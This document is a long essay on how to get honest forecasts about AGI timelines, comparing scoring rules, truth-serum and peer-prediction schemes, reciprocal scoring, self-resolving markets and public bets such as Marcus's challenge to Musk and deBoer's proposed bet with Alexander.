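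*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* proposes solving this by paying each forecaster the difference between her own score and the average score of everyone else. Her report can't change the others' scores, so she still does best by reporting her credence. The payments add up to zero, so the organiser can fix the budget in advance.

An organiser who wants a single winner can combine a proper scoring rule with a lottery. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each person's chance of the prize is (1 + own score − average of the others' scores) ÷ n. These chances add up to one, and each forecaster maximises their expected chance by reporting honestly. But the incentive weakens as the contest grows. With a hundred entrants, a $10,000 prize and quadratic scoring, an entrant who believes 20% but claims 50% loses only $9 on average.

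### How forecasting platforms score AGI questions

Metaculus uses the logarithmic rule for all its scores. It says it wants to forecast unlikely events with serious consequences, and it thinks this rule suits them better. Its Baseline score gives 0 points for saying 50% on a yes-or-no question and 100 for a perfect forecast. A forecaster who believes an event is 20% likely expects 28 points if she reports 20% and 0 if she reports 50%. The median Baseline score on resolved yes-or-no questions was 17 points in late 2023. Metaculus also publishes a Peer score, which compares each forecaster with the average of the others on the same question.

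When a question asks for a date, such as when general AI will arrive, Metaculus scores a forecast by the probability density it gave to the actual date. If the event falls outside the question's date range, the site scores the forecast as a yes-or-no prediction of whether that would happen. Metaculus also limits forecasters' confidence by requiring yes-or-no forecasts to be between 0.1% and 99.9%.

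Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and a forecast keeps counting until she changes it. If the event happens early, the remaining time counts as zero. Suppose a question on whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2030 opened at the start of 2027, a forecaster said 90% from the first day, and AGI arrived at the start of 2028. She would earn 85 points for the first year and none for the other three, an average of 21.

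This prevents her from cheating, though it seems harsh. In 2027 the question can only resolve early if the answer is yes, so she could otherwise forecast nearly 100% at the start and lower her forecast as the deadline approached. If AGI came early, that first forecast would earn a full score. If it didn't, that forecast would be only a small part of a four-year average.

In Metaculus tournaments, each person's share of the prize money depends on the square of their total Peer score, and people with negative totals get nothing. These rules make gambling attractive. A forecaster who expects a total near zero gains from taking an even chance of +20 or −20, because she wins money if it succeeds and loses none if it fails. Metaculus therefore calls the method only "essentially proper", and only for a tournament with enough independent questions for luck to average out. Questions about benchmarks,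 chip spending and AGI dates may all depend on how fast AI improves, so a tournament about AI could have dozens of questions and still reward one large gamble. Metaculus reduces this problem by changing the weights of questions it considers highly correlated.

Other platforms create different incentives. *Scoring Rules*, a comparison on the Alignment Forum, notes that Good Judgment Open scores people against the community's average Brier score, which encourages them to answer only questions they think they know more about than the community does. It adds that ranking people by trading profit discourages forecasts on long-term questions, which include most questions about AGI.

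A forecaster can also do fairly well on Metaculus by copying the community's forecast, which is usually better than any one person's. To discourage this, many tournament questions hide the community forecast at first. Copying can be sincere, however. If a researcher's own analysis suggests 60%, but she sees the community at 30% and defers to it, 30% is her credence, and she maximizes her expected score under a proper rule by reporting it. If she still believes 60%, she expects to lose points by copying. A proper rule therefore elicits what people believe after taking others' views into account, which may differ from what they would argue in an essay.

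Scores on AGI questions may come too late to influence many people. Alexander's timeline runs to 2045, so a funder who scored all of it would make the last payment almost two decades after he published it. A forecaster who expects that by then they will have changed careers or money will be worthless has little reason to care.

A funder can pay for each date as it passes. In the example of the believer and the sceptic, the payment for 2027 would arrive in January 2028. But the early dates are the weakest test, because both forecasters give them low probabilities. Someone who privately agreed with the sceptic but submitted the believer's numbers would expect to lose about $2 on the 2027 date and $40 on the 2030 date, so nearly half of the $83 expected loss depends on a payment four years away.

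## Rewarding honest forecasts before the outcome is known

A funder who pays forecasters before AGI arrives has no outcome to score them against and must therefore compare their reports with other people's. The forecasters then get their money while it is still useful to them, and its value doesn't depend on AGI. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 such schemes.

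The drawback of these schemes is that each forecaster's pay depends on what the others report. Honesty is therefore only an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else tells the truth. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cares only about her average payment should be honest whatever anyone else does.

### Peer prediction

The simplest scheme rewards people when their answers match. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a game in which two players label the same picture and score if their labels agree. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but should type "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. A forecaster with unusual information about AGI would have the same reason to leave that information out of the forecast.

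In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their answers predict someone else's. Suppose a funder asks several engineers who have privately tested a new AI system whether the result was impressive. Everyone agrees beforehand that there is a 50% chance the underlying method works. If it works, 80% of testers will see an impressive result, and if it doesn't, 30% will. An engineer who sees an impressive result should then think there is a 66% chance that another tester saw one too, while an engineer who sees a disappointing result should put that chance at 41%.

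The engineers only have to say "impressive" or "disappointing". The funder converts each answer into a forecast, 66% or 41%, that another tester chosen at random will say "impressive", and scores the forecast with the quadratic rule. If the prize is $1,000 and the other tester is honest, an engineer who saw an impressive result expects $777 for saying so and $64 less for calling it disappointing.

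To set these payments, the funder must know the 50%, 80% and 30% figures, and the engineers must agree with them. Even then, the engineers can earn more by lying together. If they all say "impressive" regardless of what they saw, each collects $887, compared with an average of $768 when everyone is honest.

Gao and colleagues tested a simple version of peer prediction in 2014 with paid online workers, who played repeatedly and could see what each combination of answers would earn. According to Lehmann, the workers soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while a comparison group paid a flat fee told the truth more often. The experiment's design favoured the flat fee, because honesty took no effort and repeated play made coordination easy. Later designs make the honest equilibrium the best-paid one, but they require each person to answer several questions. Lehmann concludes that no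 scheme fully prevents collusion.

A simpler related method, peer betting, has done better. Participants bet on how many other people will give a certain answer. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee fully explained the payments without hinting that honesty was best. In their first study, people who made these bets did more unpaid work to gather information than people on a flat fee, though less than people who bet on the real outcome. In their second, peer betting led people to admit to 10% more breaches of infection-control guidance. People have a reason to hide such breaches, so this is some evidence that payment can overcome the wish to look good.

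### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a scheme that doesn't require the funder to know what people believed beforehand. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The first part of the score is

ln(share of people who gave your answer ÷ share the group predicted would give it),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. It rewards answers that turn out more common than people expected. The second part is

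the sum, over all answers, of actual share × ln(your predicted share ÷ actual share).

This part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose a funder asks 100 forecasters whether AGI is more likely than not by 2035. Thirty say yes, and they predict on average that 35% of the group will say yes. Seventy say no and predict that 15% will say yes. The geometric means of the predicted shares are about 19% for yes and 78% for no.

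| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 19% | +0.44 | −0.01 | +0.43 |
| No | 70% | 78% | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.19 |

The people who said "no" lost points, but they had no reason to answer differently beforehand. If 15% had said "yes", as they predicted, the first part of the score would have been −0.13 for "yes" and +0.04 for "no".

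Honest answers can be expected to score best because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. People who expect AGI by 2035 usually think that view is more common than other people do. Someone who holds it should therefore expect the group to underestimate how many others share it, so her true answer is the one most likely to be more common than predicted. The argument assumes that the group is large, that its members would agree if they had the same information, and that the others answer honestly. If all 100 people say no and predict that everyone will, each scores zero, which is also the average score in the example. The group as a whole therefore scores no worse by giving an uninformative answer.

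Most experiments on the truth serum didn't explain the formula and only told people that honest answers would score best, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments (2013), people who had to donate the share of their earnings they named gave 44%, while people who knew the question was hypothetical said 77%. A third group, also asked hypothetically but told that truthful answers would earn more, said 47%. In Barrage and Lee's study of a vote on donating to a public good, 40% voted yes when the vote counted and 81% when it didn't. Telling people that honest answers would score best lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%, and it worked only on women and inexperienced participants.

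These results are encouraging, because exaggerating one's generosity is a kind of posturing. But the participants believed that lying would cost them money, and AI forecasters who have read about the truth serum will know that it does so only if the others are honest too. There is less evidence for the formula itself. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people saw only their scores after each question, and they gradually stopped claiming to recognise made-up names.

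The truth serum also works poorly for timelines because it requires a small set of fixed answers. Zhou and colleagues used it to score experts' long-term forecasts of energy prices, given as ranges. Lehmann points out that on one question a moderate price rise scored worse than either a smaller or a larger one. If a panel chose between AGI in the 2020s, 2030s and 2040s, the 2030s could likewise score worse than either of the other decades.

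### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, suggest recruiting forecasters with good records and dividing them into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster's pay depends on how close her forecast is to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea using a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without talking to each other. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the obvious one to choose.

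Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can settle on more than one answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all guess zero, all quote 100 million after a quick search, or all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and each expects careful work to lead to the same answer, only the third outcome is stable.

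In their formal model, a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the others, with weight π, which the prize determines. Her best report is

(α × her own best estimate + π × the forecast she expects from the others) ÷ (α + π).

If everyone's information is equally unbiased, a forecaster's two estimates are the same number, and she reports it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster who thinks the other group is biased should shift her report toward that bias, so they recommend using groups with strong records.

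A forecaster might also leave out something she thinks the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues address this with large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. This approach works for an obscure article, but less well for an unannounced result inside an AI company, which outsiders may have no chance of finding.

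In their first experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. Everyone received $5, and five people in each of three groups won a further $100. In the first group, the prizes went to the most accurate forecasters. In the second, which used reciprocal scoring, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In the third, the winners were drawn at random. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the group scored on outcomes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the random draw. A second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, gave −0.61, −0.51 and −0.32, so reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring on outcomes.

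The participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they had reason to trust and who were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that reciprocal scoring works when the reference group is honest and skilled, but it didn't test what happens when the group is posturing.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect US deaths from Covid. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but their combined median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was about 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and that their reported forecasts differed from their beliefs by an average of 15%.

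### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, recommended reciprocal scoring for questions about human extinction. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute used it for the long-range questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Over four stages, the tournament rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

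The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's view in four months of discussion. If all the participants had been trying to match the same group, the payments might have pushed them toward one number. The lasting gap is therefore mild evidence that both sides meant what they said, although each could also have been loyal to its own camp.

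By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on those questions overall, so the scores haven't shown which group to trust.

### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters report one after another, each seeing every earlier forecast. After each report the market closes with a fixed small probability. The final forecast, R, then takes the place of the truth. A forecaster who moved the forecast from q to r earns

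R × ln(r ÷ q) + (1 − R) × ln((1 − r) ÷ (1 − q)).

Suppose the forecast stands at 50% and a forecaster lowers it to 20%. At $100 a point, she gains $19 if the market closes at 20% and loses $22 if it closes at 50%.

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because someone who reports just before the close could sway the final forecaster. She would have a reason to exaggerate, since two confident forecasts that agree score better than two uncertain ones. If enough people report after her, their information outweighs hers and she does best by being honest. The proof also requires that forecasters share starting beliefs, that each knows something relevant, and that their pieces of information are independent of each other given the truth.

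Unlike the earlier schemes, this one doesn't reward lazy agreement. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody has improved it, so all the scored forecasters earn zero. But the last forecaster has a lot of power. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) notes that the argument for honesty depends on that person behaving properly, and that the operator of an anonymous market can count recent trades but can't tell whether different people made them.

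Two experiments tested simpler versions. In Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), online participants used play money to forecast the share of black balls in an urn. A market that paid out at its own closing price was as accurate as one that paid out on the true answer, but Lehmann suspects that many participants didn't notice the difference, because few passed the comprehension check. In a 78-person study by Slamka and colleagues (2012), self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Srinivasan and colleagues say that their own design still needs testing. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes another variant, in which a random draw settles the market, so that a final price of 30% gives "yes" a 30% chance of winning. Its argument that traders would be honest isn't fully formal.

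### Scoring a forecast against a later one

A funder could ask a forecaster now for the probability of AGI by 2035 and score her answer in 2028 against the forecast of a better-informed panel. This relies on a property of honest beliefs that Srinivasan and colleagues also use. If the panel forecasts honestly and knows everything she knows and more, her best guess of its forecast is her own credence. If she expected the panel's forecast to be higher than hers on average, she would already have a reason to raise her own.

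For example, a forecaster whose own estimate is 20% might think there is a one-in-three chance that progress will be fast and the panel will say 40%, and a two-in-three chance that it will be slow and the panel will say 10%. Her average expectation for the panel is then also 20%. If the funder pays $1,000 × (1 − squared difference between her report and the panel's forecast), she expects $980 for reporting 20% and $890 for reporting 50%. Exaggerating costs her $90, the same amount as under the quadratic rule scored on AGI itself, but the funder can pay her seven years earlier.

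Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a continuous version, in which each forecaster's pay depends on the forecast made a fixed number of places later in the sequence. Forecasters would then be paid fairly quickly, but the funder's total cost would have no upper limit.

The nearest evidence is a study by Atanasov and colleagues (2023), which scored forecasts from two past tournaments. It compared forecasts on open questions with the forecasters' consensus, and forecasts on resolved questions with the outcome. Combining the two scores identified skilled forecasters better than scores on resolved questions alone, especially early on. In one tournament, though, the consensus scores barely predicted which forecasters would be accurate. The study did not test honesty, because the forecasters didn't know about the scoring method when they made their forecasts.

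### A forecaster at 20% in a group that says 50%

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, and everyone else in her field publicly says 50%. She thinks they are exaggerating to attract funding and that they will also say 50% in a paid survey. If she thought they were sincere and well informed, she might raise her own credence, which would reduce the conflict between reporting her belief and matching their answers.

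The table shows what she can expect to earn. The truth serum row assumes that there are two possible answers, above or below 35%, and that the other 99 people all choose "above" after predicting that 5% would choose "below". It leaves out her score for predicting the group's answers.

| Method | Says 20% | Says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rule, scored on whether AGI arrives ($1,000 prize) | $840 | $750 |
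| Reciprocal scoring, or a later panel that still says 50% ($1,000 prize) | $910 | $1,000 |
| Self-resolving market that stands and closes at 50% ($100 a point) | −$22 | $0 |
| Truth serum ($100 a point) | −$161 | +$5 |

Only the first method rewards her for saying what she believes, because the other methods reward her for predicting the posture. Those methods could also keep the posture going after its original cause has gone. Even if all the other forecasters privately think 20% too, each of them earns more by saying 50% as long as the rest do.

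Anonymity removes the audience that gave people a reason to exaggerate. If a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the other group's median will fall to 20% once nobody can see who said what, and that it will otherwise stay at 50%, her best report under reciprocal scoring is 38%. Reports could fall further if people also care about being right. Suppose everyone privately believes 20% and gives equal weight to accuracy and to matching the others. Someone who expects the others to say 50% will report 35%, and someone who expects them to say 35% will report 27.5%. If everyone follows this reasoning through, they all report 20%. Karger and colleagues' Anna has a similar effect, but the others have to know she is there. An anonymous group that cares only about the money can still stay at 50%.

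A mixed reference group helps if the posturers are in the minority or exaggerate in opposite directions. If 35% of the group say 50% to sound urgent, 35% say 5% to sound sober and the rest honestly say 20%, the median is 20%. But the funder has to decide how many people of each kind to invite, and if more than half of the group say 50%, the median will be 50%.

The truth serum helps if people underestimate how many others share their private doubts. In the example, the forecaster does better by answering honestly if she expects more than 5% of the group to say "below 35%". If 15% do, that answer earns $110 and the popular one loses $11. The serum would work well in a field where many people secretly disagree with the publicly stated figure and are ready to say so in a survey. If she expects to be the only one to give the unpopular answer, it penalizes her more than any other scheme in the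 table.

Another option is to tie the timeline to something that resolves soon. In choice-matching, which Lehmann also reviews, people state a long-term view and forecast a near-term event. Each person's pay depends on her own accuracy on the near-term event and on the average accuracy of those who stated the same long-term view. She should want to be grouped with people who share her belief, because she expects them to forecast next year's benchmarks well. But if the people who say 50% privately believe 20%, someone who also believes 20% loses nothing by joining them, because their benchmark forecasts will be as good as hers. The method also requires people to agree on how the two questions are related. When researchers in Warsaw paired a question about solar panels with donations for reforestation, which could be checked, only 54% of the people they surveyed thought the two went together.

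Srinivasan and colleagues mention that a funder with enough trusted forecasters could put them last in the market. The posture would then no longer affect the payments, since the first forecaster would expect the market to close near 20% if the trusted people agreed with her. But the funder would need to know in advance who isn't posturing. The obvious candidates are people with good records on short-term questions, like the superforecasters in the first reciprocal scoring experiment, but they could be skilled forecasters and still exaggerate about AGI.

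Lehmann doesn't yet recommend any of these schemes for practical use, because the evidence for them is sparse and most people can't follow how they work. A funder who only wants to know whether a field's public timeline matches its private one might do better with an anonymous survey and a flat fee. A flat fee gives people no reason to research their answers, but it also doesn't pay them to repeat what they expect everyone else to say. If the median forecast were 20% in the anonymous survey and 50% in public, the funder would have good evidence of posturing but wouldn't know who was doing it.

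## When publicity is worth more than the stake

Unlike an anonymous survey, a public bet depends on an audience. Suppose someone has announced that AGI will probably arrive by 2030 but privately gives it a 20% chance. A critic offers an even-money bet of $1,000. With a 20% chance of winning and an 80% chance of losing, the announcer would lose $600 on average by accepting. But if refusing in public would lose them $700 worth of attention or money from readers, donors or investors, they would come out ahead by taking the bet and continuing to pretend.

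The bet exposes posturing only if the publicity is worth less to the bettor than the expected loss. At even money, that loss is the stake × (1 − 2 × the bettor's true credence in winning). The table shows how large the stake must be to deter someone who doesn't hold the belief, using invented values for the publicity.

| What accepting the bet brings | Value to the pretender | Stake needed if they privately believe 20% | Stake needed if they privately believe 45% |
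|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because only two friends know of it | $0 | Any | Any |
| 50 newsletter subscribers paying $80 for a year | $4,000 | $6,700 | $40,000 |
| A 5% better chance of a $200,000 grant | $10,000 | $16,700 | $100,000 |
| Better terms for a founder raising money | $300,000 | $500,000 | $3 million |

Most of the bets agreed so far between AI forecasters and sceptics are too small to deter anyone with a large audience from exaggerating. Modest exaggeration is even harder to deter, because someone who believes an outcome is 45% likely and bets on it at even odds, as if it were more likely than not, expects to lose only a tenth of the stake.

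Part of the value of publicity comes from being believed, and that part shrinks if observers know that pretenders bet too. Suppose half the people who announce early dates are sincere and always accept the $1,000 bet. Being fully believed is worth $900 to a pretender, being half believed is worth $450, and anyone who refuses gets nothing. If no pretender accepted, accepting would be completely convincing, so pretenders would pay $600 to gain $900. Accepting becomes less convincing as more of them do it. Once half the pretenders accept, two-thirds of the people who accept are sincere, so observers who see someone take the bet should raise their confidence in that person from 50% to 67%. Accepting is then worth exactly the $600 it costs a pretender. If being fully believed were worth $1,200 or more, every pretender would accept and observers would learn nothing.

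A public bet can attract attention even from people who doubt the bettor. A newsletter writer can gain subscribers who follow the dispute but don't believe the writer's claims. Greg Colbourn, who said he bet on extinction mainly to send a signal, could reach people who didn't believe him.

### The same stake in different hands

Two people who sincerely give AGI a 60% chance of arriving by some date may respond differently to the same bet. If they value money logarithmically, each should accept an even-money bet of up to about 39% of what they own. Offered a $5,000 bet, someone with $1 million should accept and someone with $10,000 should decline. A millionaire who privately puts the chance at 20% would expect to lose $3,000 by accepting, which is 0.3% of their wealth. An observer who treats acceptance as the test of sincerity would wrongly doubt the person with $10,000, and would wrongly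 believe the second millionaire if they accepted.

Alexander seems to have been in the poorer person's position once. Scene Wiki archives a passage from his blog in which the writer, presumably Alexander, says he would be tempted to take a bet offered by Rootclaim, a company that estimates probabilities for disputed claims, "except $100,000 is too much money". The passage also mentions an attempt to bet on whether vitamin D works against Covid, which apparently failed because the two sides couldn't agree on terms. Neither outcome shows doubt about the underlying claim.

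Scaling the stake to the bettor's wealth would make the test fairer, but in an even-money bet both people must put up the same amount. If Elon Musk had $200 billion when Gary Marcus and his allies challenged him to a $500,000 bet, the stake was like 25 cents to someone with $100,000. The $10 million version was like $5. A stake of 1% of his wealth would have been $2 billion, which no sceptic in this debate could match. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, conceded that half a million dollars was "chump change" to him, though it was real money to them. The money at stake was therefore no test of Musk's belief, and any pressure on him had to come from embarrassment.

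### Challenges that nobody accepts

The 2022 challenge succeeded as publicity. Marcus's post had close to 10,000 views within a couple of hours, according to Marcus and Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer who matched his $100,000. Other experts brought the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet beside the one between Kurzweil and Kapor, and an AI conference offered to stage a debate.

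The challenge also defined AGI, which Musk had not done, so it contributed to the debate even without a reply. AI would have to pass at least three of five tests. One was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the other four reappeared among the ten tasks in Marcus's later bet with Miles Brundage.

They also drew a conclusion from Musk's silence. If he believed what he said, they wrote, he should take the bet, and if not, he should admit that his pronouncements were "little more than off-the-cuff hunches". But a very famous person has little reason to answer a challenge even if he is sincere. By accepting, Musk would have given his critics access to his audience, and every later story about the bet would have repeated their five tests. Suppose a sincere person in his position would accept 2% of such challenges and an insincere one 1%. Someone who gave Musk a 50% chance of being sincere should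 lower it only to 49.7% when he doesn't reply. A refusal with reasons would be more useful, since readers could check whether the reasons fit his other conduct.

Marcus's sequel, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, invited Musk to bet on his guess about the end of 2025, but there was an even simpler reason to ignore it: it set no test for "smarter than any one human". Damion Hankejh, an investor, raised the offer to $10 million moments after Marcus posted it. One reader joked that he was in for $50 million, using only venture capitalists' cash.

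A large offer that nobody is likely to accept is also cheap to make. Suppose a public sceptic privately thinks there is a 70% chance that Musk is right, and offers him an even-money bet of $1 million. If Musk accepted, the sceptic would lose $400,000 on average. If there is only a one-in-fifty chance that Musk accepts, the offer costs $8,000 on average, and a newspaper article about it might be worth more than that to the sceptic. Marcus's long record of scepticism is much better evidence of what he believes than the size of his offers to Musk.

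Tyler Cowen has been pressing people worried about AI risk to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the investment advice he has had from such people was mostly optimistic. Some told him to buy Nvidia shares, and he knows prominent ones who recommend options that pay off if the stock market rises quickly. He thinks people who fear AI and people who welcome it would buy the same things, because both expect it to become extremely powerful. Advice given in private, with no audience to impress, is fairly good evidence that these people expect rapid progress, but it doesn't show whether they also fear extinction.

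### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

In February 2026 the writer Fredrik deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be roughly normal on 14 February 2029. He was open about wanting attention, writing that he hoped to "get a little juice" by making the offer. In his post's subtitle he called a wager "the only way to get anybody to take skepticism seriously anymore". A reader of Astral Codex Ten copied out deBoer's reasons for choosing Alexander, which were that Alexander had worked on *AI 2027*, was interested in prediction markets, and had grown irritated with him.

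Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a market on a site that uses play money, lists all 17 conditions. DeBoer would win only if every one of them held, including:

- unemployment no higher than 18%
- real GDP between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level
- productivity growth of no more than 8% in any year, or 20% over the three years
- employment in professional and business services down by no more than 35%
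- no occupational category losing half its jobs

The economist Arnold Kling pointed out in *AI and the Economy* that the bet's terms work against deBoer because he wins only if every condition holds. If each of the 17 conditions had a 97% chance of holding and they were independent, all of them would hold only 60% of the time. Traders on Manifold also gave deBoer about a 60% chance. On a second Manifold market, *Will the US economy still be normal*, a commenter put the prices of the individual conditions between 87% and 92%. At 90% each, 17 independent conditions would all hold only 17% of the time, so a price of 60% makes sense only if traders expected the conditions to fail together in a single upheaval. Few people trade in these markets and no real money is at stake, so the prices are only a rough guide.

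Several traders complained that the conditions measured the wrong thing. Unemployment could reach 17% and GDP could grow by 30% in three years, and deBoer would still win a bet that nothing dramatic would happen. But he could lose because of one small occupation, since "occupational category" might mean a broad group such as healthcare support or a narrow one such as interpreters and translators, whose jobs AI already threatens. A comment under Kling's post, apparently by deBoer, explains the wide margins. Unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and he had found it hard to set thresholds that another such crisis wouldn't cross.

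Taking deBoer's side in the bet would not show that someone was a sceptic. Kling isn't persuaded by scepticism about AI and expects many or all of the benchmarks to fall within six or eight years, but he would have picked the same side as deBoer. He gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, and at that probability an even-money $5,000 bet gains $1,000 on average.

Alexander declined the date but replied, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game," as quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. He put his median for AGI in the early 2030s and thought changes this large might not reach the economy until some years later. The blog post describes his offer as a conditional acceptance, but deBoer saw it as a retreat. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026),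 he accused AI's promoters of making an extravagant claim and then falling back on a weaker one when pressed. The two men had not agreed on terms by 18 February, and they do not appear to have done so since.

DeBoer's complaint is weak when applied to Alexander. In the interview, deBoer's example of an extravagant claim was a prediction of mass job losses by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Alexander's refusal to bet can't show whether Amodei means what he says. Alexander notes in *My AI Opinions* that his own timeline was already slightly longer than the *AI 2027* group's median when the scenario came out. The figures he published in June imply at most about a 6% chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs by early 2029. He therefore had good reason to refuse an even-money bet on that date, unless he thought one of the other conditions would fail.

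Alexander's counter-offer isn't strong evidence of belief either. His June figures imply a little under a 20% chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs by early 2036, assuming that his figures for AGI and for its spread through the economy are independent and that the probability is distributed evenly between the dates he gives. That alone wouldn't justify an even-money bet. But "the same bet" with the same thresholds would be much easier for him to win over ten years than over three. GDP would pass the 35% limit if it grew by just over 3% a year. Productivity would pass its 20% limit at about 1.8% a year, and TBPN Digest reports growth of 1.4% a year over the past decade and 2.7% in 2025. A decade of good but ordinary growth could therefore win Alexander the bet without AGI. DeBoer would have needed to rewrite the limits before accepting, and until he did, Alexander risked as little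 by making the counter-offer as deBoer had by making the original.

When Alexander published his timeline that June, his readers were still looking for terms that would settle sooner. One reader of Astral Codex Ten thought a 10% fall in jobs by about 2030 was a more reasonable bet, because even that would mean something radical had happened. Another replied that progress might be uneven, with several years of little change followed by a year of rapid change. In that case, someone who was right about 2036 would lose a short bet.

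### A million dollars spent on a warning

An expensive bet can fail to test what the bettor believes, even if he pays when he loses. In March 2023, during a run of American bank failures, James Medlock, a pseudonymous Twitter user, offered to bet $1 million that the United States would not enter hyperinflation. Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, accepted on his own terms. He would put up $1 million against one bitcoin, then worth about $26,000, and would win if bitcoin reached $1 million within 90 days.

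Someone who expected that price could have made far more by buying bitcoin. A million dollars would have bought about 38 bitcoins, worth $38 million if the prediction came true, whereas winning the bet would have brought Srinivasan only one bitcoin. He conceded in early May, more than a month before the deadline, with bitcoin still below $30,000. He paid $500,000 each to Medlock, bitcoin developers, and a charity that gives cash to poor people. He said he had burned a million dollars to warn people that the government was printing trillions.

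The payment is good evidence that Srinivasan wanted people to hear the warning, and he may well have been sincere about the danger to the dollar, but it is poor evidence that he expected bitcoin to reach $1 million by June. At a credence of 1%, his expected loss would have been almost the whole million, and at 10% it would still have been most of it. If the attention was worth a million dollars to him, he could have made the bet at either credence. A wealthy person who wanted governments to prepare for AGI could do the same with a bet on 2028, and might consider the money well spent even if they lost.

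### Forecasters who care how they look

Economists have modelled forecasters who care about their reputation and stake no money. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, compares two kinds of reward. In one model, the audience judges how well informed a forecaster is by comparing the forecast with what happens, which gives forecasters a reason to move toward the conventional view. In the other, forecasters compete in a contest that only the most accurate one wins, which gives them a reason to move away from it.

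A forecaster who wants to look well informed has a reason to move her public forecast toward the conventional date. Suppose the conventional date for AGI is 2050 and a researcher's private evidence points to 2030. She gives the two equal weight, so her honest forecast is 2040. If she says 2040, an audience that expects honesty can infer that her evidence pointed to 2030. But if AGI arrives around 2040, as she expects, her evidence will look ten years off. She would look better informed if the audience thought her evidence had pointed to 2040. She therefore says 2045, halfway between 2040 and 2050, because an honest forecaster with that evidence would say the same.

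An audience that understands this will stop taking exact dates at face value. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's equilibrium, forecasts are no longer biased but become imprecise. The researcher can credibly convey only something broad, such as "sooner than most people think". This is one possible reason public figures give vague dates for AGI, though many may simply be unsure.

The contest works like a forecasting tournament with a single prize, so the researcher exaggerates whatever sets her apart and might say 2035. Public debate about AGI often resembles this contest, because people remember whoever made the boldest correct call. But unlike in either model, the outcome may come after the forecaster has retired. Until then, audiences can judge her only by what they already believe or by how interesting she is.

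A sceptic's challenge is better at catching a researcher who publishes too early a date than one who publishes too late a date. Suppose she believes 2040. If she says 2035, an even-money bet on AGI by 2035 should put her off. If she says 2045, she will gladly take an even-money bet on AGI by 2045, because she thinks the odds favour her. Accepting would make her look sincere, though she had moved her date five years to look respectable. To expose her, someone would have to offer her the other side of the bet, against AGI by 2045, and few people think to do that when a forecast is moderate.

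### Paying for accurate answers

The closest experimental evidence on whether money removes insincere answers comes from surveys about politics. American Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. Some may believe their answers, and others may be showing support for their party.

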